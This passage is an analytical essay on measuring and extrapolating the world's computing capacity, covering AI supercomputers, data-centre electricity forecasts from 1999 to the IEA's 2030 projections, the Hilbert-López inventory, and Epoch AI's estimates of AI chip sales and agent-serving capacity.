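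A complete list would still be a poor guide to AI capacity, because AI programs use 16-bit, 8-bit or shorter numbers. Chips process these much faster than 64-bit numbers, and AI chip designers have concentrated on the shorter formats. Eagle is only 27% faster than Fugaku on Linpack, but its peak 8-bit speed is almost seven times Fugaku's. TOP500 also publishes a mixed-precision benchmark, which does much of the calculation with shorter numbers. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast on that test as on Linpack, and a SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips runs 24 times as fast. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is second to LineShine on Linpack but more than twice as fast as LineShine in mixed precision.

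### A separate count of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset to fill this gap. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results. They checked each candidate by hand and added systems from company announcements and from the TOP500 itself. Each system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. This gave them 501 systems from the study period and 225 older ones.

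They defined a system's performance as the combined advertised peak speed of its chips, mostly at 16-bit precision, so no test was needed. They fitted their trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

| Quantity for leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
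| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold |

Performance doubled every nine months, while power and cost doubled about every year. Most of the performance growth came from higher spending. If cost grew 1.9-fold a year and performance 2.5-fold, performance per dollar improved by about 30% a year. Larger budgets then account for 70% of the rise in performance, measured on a logarithmic scale.

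Pilz and colleagues compare their result with the speed of the fastest TOP500 machine, which they say grew by 45% a year between 1994 and 2023, citing Benhari and colleagues. That seems too low for the whole period. The record speed rose about a millionfold between ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022, or 74% a year, while 25 years of growth at 45% would give a factor of only 11,000. The 45% figure is close to the rate since 2013. AI supercomputers still grew considerably faster, but the gap between their growth and the TOP500's long-run growth is smaller than the comparison suggests.

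The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the AI computing capacity that meets the definition. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. These gaps matter less for a trend in the largest systems than for a world total, because the largest systems are hard to hide and companies often boast about them. But the dataset includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

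The choice of series worries me more than the coverage. The trend of 2.5-fold a year comes from the ten fastest systems at each date. The performance of the single fastest system has grown much less steadily, according to yearly figures from Pilz and colleagues. The record grew sevenfold, or 48% a year, from Summit in June 2019 to a Meta cluster in June 2024. Colossus then raised it eightfold in nine months. Over the whole period, the record grew about twofold a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the record in mid-2024 would not have predicted Colossus.

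Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The real shift may have been larger, because companies are less open about their machines. The organisations that submit to the TOP500 therefore own a shrinking share of the world's large machines. The company-owned Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.

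Pilz and colleagues then extend their trends from Colossus to June 2030. The leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, with a 16-bit speed of $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s. (At the twofold annual growth of the record itself, the speed would be less than half that.) They think the chips and the money are achievable, given the growth in chip production and the spending companies have announced. They doubt that a single site could get enough power. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses, and permits, equipment shortages and local opposition could all get in the way. They expect companies to spread training across several sites instead, which would make the size of the largest system a poor measure of what a company can train. The projected growth also depends on AI earning enough to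 justify the investment.

### The largest data centres in 2026

Epoch AI has since tracked the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Colossus 2, built by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, reached 1.1 million in July.

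The fit has only ten data points, and each is an estimate. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates at random within their likely errors, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Over three years, those two rates compound to increases of 12-fold and 130-fold. The series also starts when the first data centres of the AI boom were opening, which is a sensible starting point but means the series covers only the boom.

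The power record has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Together the two rates imply that computing capacity per watt has improved by about 40% a year, slightly faster than Pilz and colleagues found for earlier systems.

So far the sites are ahead of the 2025 extrapolation. Pilz and colleagues projected 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 gigawatt for June 2027. Colossus 2 passed 1 million H100-equivalents about a year early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at New Carlisle, an Amazon site used by Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026, seven months before the projected date for 1 gigawatt. The comparison is inexact because Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds for this projection and Epoch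 AI uses 8-bit speeds, although both give the same number of H100-equivalents for any chip that, like the H100, runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A bigger problem is that a data centre can house several separate clusters, so the largest site may not be the largest machine for training.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the record to keep rising smoothly. In June 2026 it forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several bigger ones are due to open. The largest, Meta's Hyperion, would have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028 if Meta finishes on time, though delays are more common than early openings. The fitted trend gives about 5.2 million for that date, so even without a delay the record would be some 30% below the trend, but still within the range Epoch AI considers likely.

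Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, much more than the earlier dataset, but it focused mostly on the United States. The best-documented large Chinese site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A larger Chinese site could exist without appearing in the data, as LineShine did until its owner submitted a result.

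Power is the simplest way to compare the two kinds of machine, because it doesn't depend on the precision of the arithmetic. LineShine, first on the TOP500, draws 42 megawatts. Colossus 2, which isn't on the list, has computing equipment that can draw about 946 megawatts, 22 times as much. The five exaflop machines on the list together use about 151 megawatts, less than a sixth of what Colossus 2's equipment can draw.

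## Cloud data centres and the forecasts of their electricity use

Since the 1990s analysts have also used electricity use to track the growth of total computing, but the two are only loosely connected. Between 2010 and 2018 the computing done in the world's data centres grew several-fold while their electricity use hardly changed, so forecasts based on earlier growth were far too high. Their electricity use has since more than doubled, so a forecast that extended the flat years would have been too low.

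### More work from fewer machines

A company that runs its own servers often gives each application a separate machine, powerful enough for the busiest hour of the year. The machine is lightly used for most of the year, but even an idle server draws a large part of the power it uses at full load.

Virtualisation software divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Operators can then move the work of many lightly used servers onto a few busy ones, which engineers call consolidation. Suppose a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 watts at full load, with power rising in a straight line between the two. If $n$ servers each run at a fraction $u$ of full load, together they draw

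$$P = n(100 + 100u) \text{ watts}$$

Ten servers at 10% load draw 10 × 110 = 1,100 watts. Two servers at 50% load do the same work and draw 2 × 150 = 300 watts. Using two servers instead of ten cuts the number of servers by 80% and the power by 73%, without any improvement in the chips.

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can take consolidation further than a single company can, because they rent the same machines to many customers whose busy hours differ. Their data centres also use a smaller share of their electricity for cooling. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient "hyperscale" data centre, the largest kind, and over 30% in companies' own less efficient data centres. If the ten servers are in a less efficient data centre and the two are in a hyperscale one, the totals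 including cooling are about 1,570 and 320 watts, almost a fivefold difference.

Some devices, called thin clients, leave most processing and storage to a remote server. A cheap phone can run a demanding program this way, so its chip is a poor measure of how much computing its owner uses. Corcoran and Andrae expected the switch from desktop computers to laptops and thin clients to help reduce devices' electricity use, even as networks and data centres expanded.

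### Half of the electric grid

In May 1999 the Forbes columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills published an article called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the emails in which Lovins, an energy analyst, disputed its figures. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and chips used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Part of their case was that web traffic was doubling every three months, the same false growth rate that misled investors in fibre.

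The projection is hard to reconcile with the article's own figures. Huber and Mills put the growth of total US electricity use at about 3% a year, or 34% over ten years. Even if computers had taken all of this growth, their share would have risen only to

$$\frac{13 + 34}{134} \approx 35\%$$

At that growth rate, computers could have reached half of the total only if all other electricity use had shrunk by almost a quarter.

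Their starting figure was also much too high. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) compared Mills's assumptions with measurements. Mills assumed that a PC with its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but a PC and monitor drew 150 to 200. He also assumed 1,000 watts for every router, when most of Cisco's routers used about 100. And he mistook annual sales of 40 million computers for growth in the installed base.

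Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. They then estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, accounted for about 3% of US electricity use, compared with Mills's 13%.

Mills defended his figure as a ballpark estimate and told Lovins that a 1995 government survey had put computers in commercial buildings alone at 4% of national supply. That suggests Koomey's 3% was low, but it is still far below 13%. Koomey also cited national electricity sales, which grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1% a year after that, as internet use took off. The sales figures are weaker evidence than the measurements, because demand from factories or heating could have slowed for unrelated reasons.

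By 2010, data centres used about 2% of US electricity. NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, compares this figure with the 1999 forecast of half. The 2% excludes PCs and office equipment, but they could not have made up the difference.

### From data traffic to electricity

Sixteen years after the Forbes article, Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, published scenarios for the whole world up to 2030. Both worked for the equipment maker Huawei. They started with about 196 terawatt-hours (TWh) for data centres in 2010, where a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and calculated each later year from the one before:

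$$E_{t+1} = E_t \times \frac{T_{t+1}}{T_t} \times (1 - s)$$

Here $E$ is electricity use, $T$ is data traffic and $s$ is the yearly fall in electricity use per unit of traffic. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for their inputs.

| Scenario | Growth in traffic, 2010–2030 | Efficiency gain per year to 2021 | Data-centre electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 57-fold | 15% | about 1,100 TWh |
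| Expected | 76-fold | 10% | about 3,000 TWh |
| Worst | 111-fold | 5% | about 8,000 TWh |

In every scenario, they assumed that efficiency would improve by only 5% a year from 2022 onward, because they expected smaller gains from Moore's law. If the 15% gain continued to 2030, the best scenario would give about 420 TWh instead of 1,100.

The three results correspond to between 3 and 13% of the world's electricity. A higher figure from the same paper, 51%, is the worst case for all communication technology, including televisions, phones, networks and the manufacture of equipment. Andrae and Edler called their worst case dramatic and doubted it would happen, because of the cost. The wide range comes from compounding. For wireless networks alone, their 2030 figures run from 34 to 2,800 TWh. According to Data Center Dynamics, Andrae has since revised his predictions down, but the old figures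 still circulate without their context.

The scenarios were already too high by 2020. Data centres used about 660 TWh that year in the expected scenario and about 345 TWh in the best one, while the IEA's figures imply that they used roughly 260 TWh. Andrae and Edler thought the most likely path for communication technology was around the average of the best and expected scenarios. For data centres, this average is about 2,000 TWh in 2030, more than twice the IEA's current projection.

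### Counting servers instead of traffic

Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, worked from the equipment itself. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, describe this bottom-up method, which combines the number of devices installed in each type of data centre with the electricity each device uses. In simplified form, the sum is

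$$E = \sum_j \text{PUE}_j \sum_i N_{ij} \times e_{ij}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of devices of kind $i$ in data centres of type $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the electricity one of them uses in a year. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a building's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A building with no cooling or other overheads would have a PUE of 1.

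Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). In the table below, a compute instance is a virtual machine running on a physical server.

| World's data centres | 2018 level as a multiple of 2010 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26 |
| Data traffic | 11 |
| Compute instances | 6.5 |
| Physical servers | 1.3 |
| Electricity use | 1.06 |

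Electricity use rose from 194 to 205 TWh, or 6%, while the number of compute instances rose by 550%. Electricity per instance therefore fell by 20% a year. The number of physical servers grew by 30%, but each ran five times as many instances as in 2010, so counting servers would have missed most of the increase in work.

Better cooling is much of the reason the total stayed flat. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge, citing the study, reported that the computing equipment's own electricity use rose from 92 to 130 TWh. Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that cooling and other overheads fell from about 102 to 75 TWh, which offset more than two-thirds of the increase.

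The results also show that Andrae and Edler underestimated how fast electricity per unit of traffic would fall. It fell by about 25% a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with 15% in their best scenario. They did not overestimate traffic, which grew by about 35% a year over the same period, compared with an average of 24% a year up to 2030 in their expected scenario. Traffic therefore grew elevenfold in eight years, and a 15% yearly efficiency gain would have let electricity use triple. In the example of the ten servers, almost all of the power goes to keeping the machines switched on, so electricity use depends far more on how many are running than on how much data passes through them.

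Masanet and colleagues had weaker data on computing than on electricity. The amount of computation in an instance varies, since one virtual machine may do far more than another, and the definition of an instance comes from Cisco, whose device counts were inconsistent. Their electricity total is also an estimate, because no official body collected worldwide figures.

Even an approximate total helps in checking other claims. Masanet and Lei use it to check a widely repeated estimate of the emissions from watching Netflix, which assumed that the data centres behind the service used around 370 TWh a year. That is 1.8 times the consumption of all the world's data centres combined.

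### Why the flat years ended

Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA (2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). If their use had kept growing at the 2010 to 2018 rate of less than 1% a year, it would have been about 215 TWh in 2025, less than half the actual figure.

The change probably began soon after the study's last year of data. The IEA puts growth at 12% a year over the five years to 2024, which implies about 235 TWh in 2019, not far above the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues estimated for 2018. The change was even clearer in the United States. A 2016 report by Arman Shehabi and colleagues projected that data centres there would use about 73 TWh in 2020, almost the same as in 2014. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton calls that report the definitive source of its time and says US data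 centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity.

Masanet and colleagues concluded that the available efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant for one more doubling of demand, provided that companies and governments kept working to improve efficiency. The number of instances had been doubling about every three years, so at that pace their conclusion applied only until about 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned that demand from AI could outpace efficiency gains later in the decade.

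Andrae was more critical of assuming that the plateau would continue. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, he objected to studies that used past power use to predict future use, and to the idea that chips would keep improving at the old rate forever. He was right to object, although his own forecasts had been too high.

Some of the gains that kept electricity use flat could happen only once. The average PUE fell from about 2.1 in 2010 to 1.6 in 2018, and eliminating the remaining overheads entirely would save only another 37%. Smaller traditional data centres ran 79% of compute instances in 2010, but by 2018 cloud data centres ran 89%, so few instances were left to move. Consolidation also has a limit. In the earlier example, going from ten servers to two saved 800 watts, but putting all the work on a single server at full load would save only 100 more and leave no room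 for busy periods.

Demand from AI arrived as these savings were running out. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so a forecast based only on efficiency would have predicted that AI's electricity use would fall steeply. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But generating video or running a long series of AI steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text query, and major providers reported that their active users had tripled in a year.

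### Projections for 2030 and the queue for the grid

The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity and almost the same as the 945 TWh it projected a year earlier. Reaching it would require growth of about 14% a year from 2025. Extending the 12% annual growth of the five years to 2024 would give about 855 TWh, and extending the 17% growth of 2025 would give about 1,060 TWh. The IEA's projection falls between the two, but it is based mainly on the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, adjusted for limits on supply, rather than on a fitted trend.

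The IEA uses scenarios that run to 2035 to show the uncertainty. In the lowest, AI spreads more slowly, local bottlenecks delay construction, and electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh. Since it levels off after 2030, this scenario suggests use of up to about 700 TWh in that year. In the highest scenario, use exceeds 1,700 TWh by 2035. Another scenario has the same demand as the central one but faster efficiency gains, and ends at about 970 TWh. In its 2026 update, the IEA considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely than it did in 2025, because chips, grid equipment and connections are all in short supply, but it sees more room for growth afterwards.

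Some analysts look instead at data centres' applications for grid connections. These applications are a poor forecast because companies will not build every project. For example, only about a fifth of US data-centre projects that plan to generate their own power from gas on site have started clearing land or building. A developer who needs one site can also apply in several places and keep the first application that succeeds.

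Data centres that do open often need less power than their developers requested. The IEA notes that developers tend to request oversized connections and then fill their buildings with servers gradually. If a developer applies for 100 megawatts in each of three places, builds at one of them, and draws an average of 50 megawatts there after a few years, the applications will have added 300 megawatts to the queue, six times what the data centre uses.

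Grid connection queues can also miss some demand, since a data centre with its own gas turbines may not need a connection. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is substantial compared with the average draw of about 108 gigawatts implied by its central projection for 2030, but most developers still prefer the grid.

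### Five owners

A few companies own a growing share of this computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers, including Nvidia and Huawei, and starts in 2024 because earlier records are less complete.

If the five companies' share kept rising by eight percentage points every seven quarters, they would own all the world's capacity by early 2032. This is another trend with a ceiling, and other buyers, such as SpaceXAI with its Colossus 2, are still building. Other owners can also gain capacity while their share falls. If the world total tripled while their share fell from 37 to 29%, their capacity would more than double. Owners also rent much of their capacity to others, as Amazon does at the New Carlisle site that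 Anthropic uses.

Device counts have therefore become a poor measure of capacity. Counts of PCs and phones in use exclude the data centres that do a growing share of their work, and a count of servers gives an ordinary machine the same weight as one filled with AI chips. Multiplying each count by performance, as Hilbert and López did, corrects for differences between machines but not for how heavily they are used. Their method would show an 80% fall in capacity after the ten servers in the example were consolidated, although the amount of computing stayed the same.

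Forecasts of computing capacity now depend much more on the budgets of a few companies. The five largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by another 75% in 2026. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Further growth at that pace would need outside money, so it would be sensitive to how much investors expect AI to earn. On average each of the five owns about 14% of the world's AI computing capacity, so if one of them postponed its purchases, growth in the world total could slow visibly.

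## The world's total computing capacity: from the 1986–2007 inventory to AI chips

Two groups of researchers have tried to add up the world's computing capacity. Hilbert and López covered almost every kind of general-purpose computer, from pocket calculators to supercomputers, but stopped at 2007. Epoch AI covers only AI chips, starting with sales in 2022. Both multiply the number of machines by each machine's performance, and both have published growth rates that are easy to extrapolate.

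### The inventory of 60 technologies

Hilbert and López used more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computing. They took data on supercomputers from the TOP500 list and the speeds of ordinary computers from historical collections of performance data. The 60 technologies they covered also include ones for storage and communication, from vinyl records to mobile phones. Earlier inventories of the world's information covered 25 to 33 technologies.

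Hilbert and López made estimates for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Some of the data they needed were too scarce for a yearly series. The four evenly spaced years give three periods of growth, which they considered the minimum for telling whether growth is linear, exponential or S-shaped.

They measured computing in instructions per second and divided computers into two groups. The general-purpose group consists of personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. The application-specific group consists of processors built into other equipment for one task, such as the microcontrollers in microwaves and cars. It also includes graphics processors (GPUs), which at the time mostly drew images on screens. They note that in theory even a roulette wheel belongs in this group, because it generates random numbers. Their inventory covers all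 of the first group but only three kinds of processor in the second.

In 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ instructions per second. Their capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986, more than twice as fast as the capacity for telecommunication or storage. Broadcasting capacity grew by only 6% a year, about as fast as the world economy.

These figures understate how far computing pulled ahead, because the storage and communication figures include improvements in software. Hilbert and López converted all stored and transmitted data into the size it would have with the best compression available in 2007. Video from 1986 was uncompressed, so a disk full of it counted for only a sixtieth as much as the same disk full of video in 2007. In one of their examples, if the number of devices doubles, the hardware capacity of each device triples, and compression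 improves sixfold, the world stores 36 times as much. For computing they counted only the hardware, so a better method that halves the work of a calculation adds nothing to their total.

The mix of general-purpose machines changed greatly in those 21 years. In 1986 pocket calculators accounted for 41% of the capacity, ahead of personal computers (33%), servers and mainframes (17%) and game consoles (9%). By 2007 personal computers accounted for 66%, game consoles 25%, mobile phones 6% and servers 3%. An analyst who had followed only calculators, the largest class in 1986, would have missed nearly all the growth. Server capacity still grew about 2,600-fold despite its falling share, because the total grew about 15,000-fold.

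Growth was faster still once the application-specific processors are included.

| Year | Instructions per second, both groups | Average growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $7.3 \times 10^{14}$ | |
| 1993 | $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ | 63% a year |
| 2000 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 87% a year |
| 2007 | $1.96 \times 10^{20}$ | 95% a year |

The growth rate rose in each period, as GPUs overtook microcontrollers in the mid-1990s and came to dominate the total. An exponential fitted to all four years has a growth rate of about 80%, which is lower than the actual rate in the last two periods.

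In 2011 Hilbert and López compared their 2007 figure for general-purpose computers with one human brain, which they said could produce up to $10^{17}$ nerve impulses per second. They described the two numbers as being in the same ballpark, although one is 64 times the other. The brain figure is also a maximum, corresponding to 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all firing 1,000 times a second. If neurons fire about once a second on average, the figure drops to $10^{14}$, and the world's computers match 64,000 brains instead of 64. More fundamentally, a nerve impulse is not an instruction, and nobody knows how many instructions a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one. The comparison therefore conveys how large the 2007 figure is but not what the machines could do.

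The inventory ends in 2007 because that was the last year with reliable worldwide statistics. Naik extended it to 2014 by applying the old growth rates, so the extension doesn't test whether those rates continued. Epoch AI's data come from a new count, but of a much narrower set of machines.

### From company revenue to a number of chips

Most companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue in their earnings reports and divides it among the types of chip they were selling. The estimate then works like this:

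$$C = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{p_i} \times k_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the revenue from chips of type $i$, $p_i$ is their average price, and $k_i$ is the chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes about $23.3 billion in revenue to Nvidia's B300, at an average price of $43,000, which works out to 541,000 chips. Each performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

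An error in the price causes an error of similar size in the estimated number of chips. If buyers had paid $50,000 on average, the same revenue would correspond to 14% fewer chips. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. It trusts its Nvidia figures most, because it can check them against some shipment totals that Nvidia has disclosed. It estimates Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon it has only indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports, so it trusts those figures least.

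The H100-equivalent also has a weakness, because it measures chips only by their 8-bit speed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A company that switches from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can therefore do about twice the work on the same chip, but the chip's H100-equivalent rating doesn't change. The move from 32 to 8 bits should have made chips about four times faster, and there is little or no room to reduce the number of bits further. Extrapolating from chip speeds that span this change assumes a gain that chip designers can't repeat.

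In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, the estimate was roughly 20 million for the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the difference came from late-2025 sales that the January figure left out, because its data for Nvidia and Google ended around the start of November.

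The number of chips sold was also about 20 million, because the many chips weaker than an H100 happened to offset the more powerful recent ones. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales rose 55%, from 1.75 million to 2.70 million chips, while the capacity they added rose 4.2-fold. The average chip went from about half an H100 to 1.4 H100s, so more powerful chips account for about 70% of the growth in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of the more powerful chips were also more expensive, with the B300's average price 1.7 times the H100's.

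### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that they had grown 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's October figure, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, is below that interval. Both can be right, because the interval is calculated by assuming a constant growth rate and doesn't account for changes in that rate.

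Most of the revision came from the choice of start date. The slowdown was already visible in the January data, where sales grew 2.6-fold a year between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Fitting a single trend line from 2022 averaged this slower growth with the surge of 2023.

Epoch AI's data also cover more manufacturers in later years. They include Nvidia from 2022 and Google from the end of that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. The table below adds up the January estimates for the third quarter of each year, first for every manufacturer with data and then for Nvidia and Google alone.

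| Third quarter | All manufacturers with data (H100-equivalents sold) | Growth | Nvidia and Google only | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 74,000 (Nvidia only) | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3-fold | 394,000 | 5.3-fold |
| 2024 | 1,361,000 | 3.5-fold | 1,015,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2.9-fold | 3,169,000 | 3.1-fold |

Across all manufacturers, growth appears to slow every year. For Nvidia and Google alone, it dropped sharply after 2023 and then rose a little. Epoch AI thought the missing manufacturers hardly affected the trend, because they made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. In its own table, however, they account for a quarter of the capacity sold in the first three months of 2024. More than half of their share came from Amazon, whose figures are the least certain.

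It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence that it is, but the evidence was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips, but its accounts up to July 2026 included no revenue from them.

Both rates measure growth in sales, although the January page presented its result as growth in total available capacity. Sales and installed capacity grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth. In an earlier Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia but goes back to 2017, quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, but installed capacity grew only 1.7-fold because there was already a large stock of older chips. Installed capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2024, when sales growth had slowed. From 2019 to 2024, it grew 2.3-fold a year.

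These rates give very different totals for the end of 2030 when applied to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Nvidia's installed stock, 2019–2024 | 1.3 billion |
| 2.5-fold | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.0 billion |
| 3.3-fold | Quarterly sales since 2022 | 7.8 billion |

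Projected over five years, the January and October rates give results that differ fourfold, even though both rates come from the same research group and method and largely the same data. The ends of the January interval, 2.7 and 4.1, give projections of 2.9 billion and 23 billion.

Splitting the trend into its causes, as Moore did for chips in 1975, is more useful than fitting another curve. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of 2.2-fold a year in the capacity bought, a little below the October rate of 2.5. The faster gains in performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025 may explain the gap. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. If it keeps growing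 by 70% a year, after five years it would be 14 times as high, or about 14% of today's gross world product. That is hard to imagine unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. If chips improve at the historical rate, increasing capacity 2.5-fold a year for five years would take a 26-fold rise in spending, and increasing it 3.3-fold a year would take a rise of more than 100-fold.

### A near match that proves nothing

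Suppose that in 2007 someone had extended the 58% growth rate of general-purpose computing to 2025:

$$6.4 \times 10^{18} \times 1.58^{18} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ instructions per second}$$

An H100 can carry out about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, so 20 million H100-equivalents can carry out about $4 \times 10^{22}$. The two numbers differ by a factor of only 1.7 after almost 4,000-fold growth, which looks like a success for extrapolation.

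The 58% trend and the AI total cover different machines. The trend includes PCs, phones, servers and game consoles but not GPUs, while the AI total includes only GPUs and similar chips. Testing the forecast would require a 2025 count of PCs, phones and other general-purpose machines.

The inventory's application-specific group, which includes GPUs, seems a more natural comparison. Its capacity was about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ instructions per second in 2007 and had grown by 86% a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ by 2025, more than 300 times the AI chip stock. This isn't a fair test either, because the group also includes microcontrollers and the graphics cards in home computers.

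The units don't match either. An instruction on a 2007 PC might handle a 32-bit or 64-bit number, and AI chips are far slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 8-bit. Microsoft's Eagle, the cloud system on the TOP500 list, reached about 38 trillion 64-bit operations per second per H100-equivalent. At that speed, 20 million H100-equivalents would perform $7.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second, about a thirtieth of the extrapolated figure.

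The agreement also depends on the year. At the end of 2024, the AI chip stock was slightly below the line, which rises 58% a year. The stock tripled in 2025, and if it keeps tripling every year, it will be about six times as high as the line by the end of 2027.

### Capacity for running AI agents

Peak 8-bit speed is a particularly poor guide to how many AI agents the world's chips can run. Agents are AI systems that carry out long series of steps, such as writing and testing a program. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The figure for agents comes from the index that includes memory and communication between chips.

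Memory matters because language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. It performs about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can do roughly 600 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. If it serves a single user, it does two operations per byte and spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Serving 300 users at once keeps its arithmetic units busy, because it can use each parameter 300 times after reading it.

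Long tasks make this sharing harder. The chip also has to store a record of the text the model has processed for each user, and this record grows with every step an agent takes, so fewer users fit into memory at once. More memory, faster memory and fast links that let several chips share one model all help. A new chip can therefore improve on older ones much more in running agents than in 8-bit speed.

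By Epoch AI's figures, the capacity for running agents rose by 77% relative to 8-bit capacity in that year. This suggests that memory and links improved faster than arithmetic, though a single year may include a jump from one generation of chips to the next. If both rates continued for three years, capacity for running agents would grow 97-fold and 8-bit capacity 18-fold, so a forecast of AI computing capacity has to specify the kind of work.

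In May 2026, Epoch AI thought a computing shortage was likely soon, particularly for work that involves long texts, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting a GPU had already risen by about 30% that year.

### Packaging, memory and power

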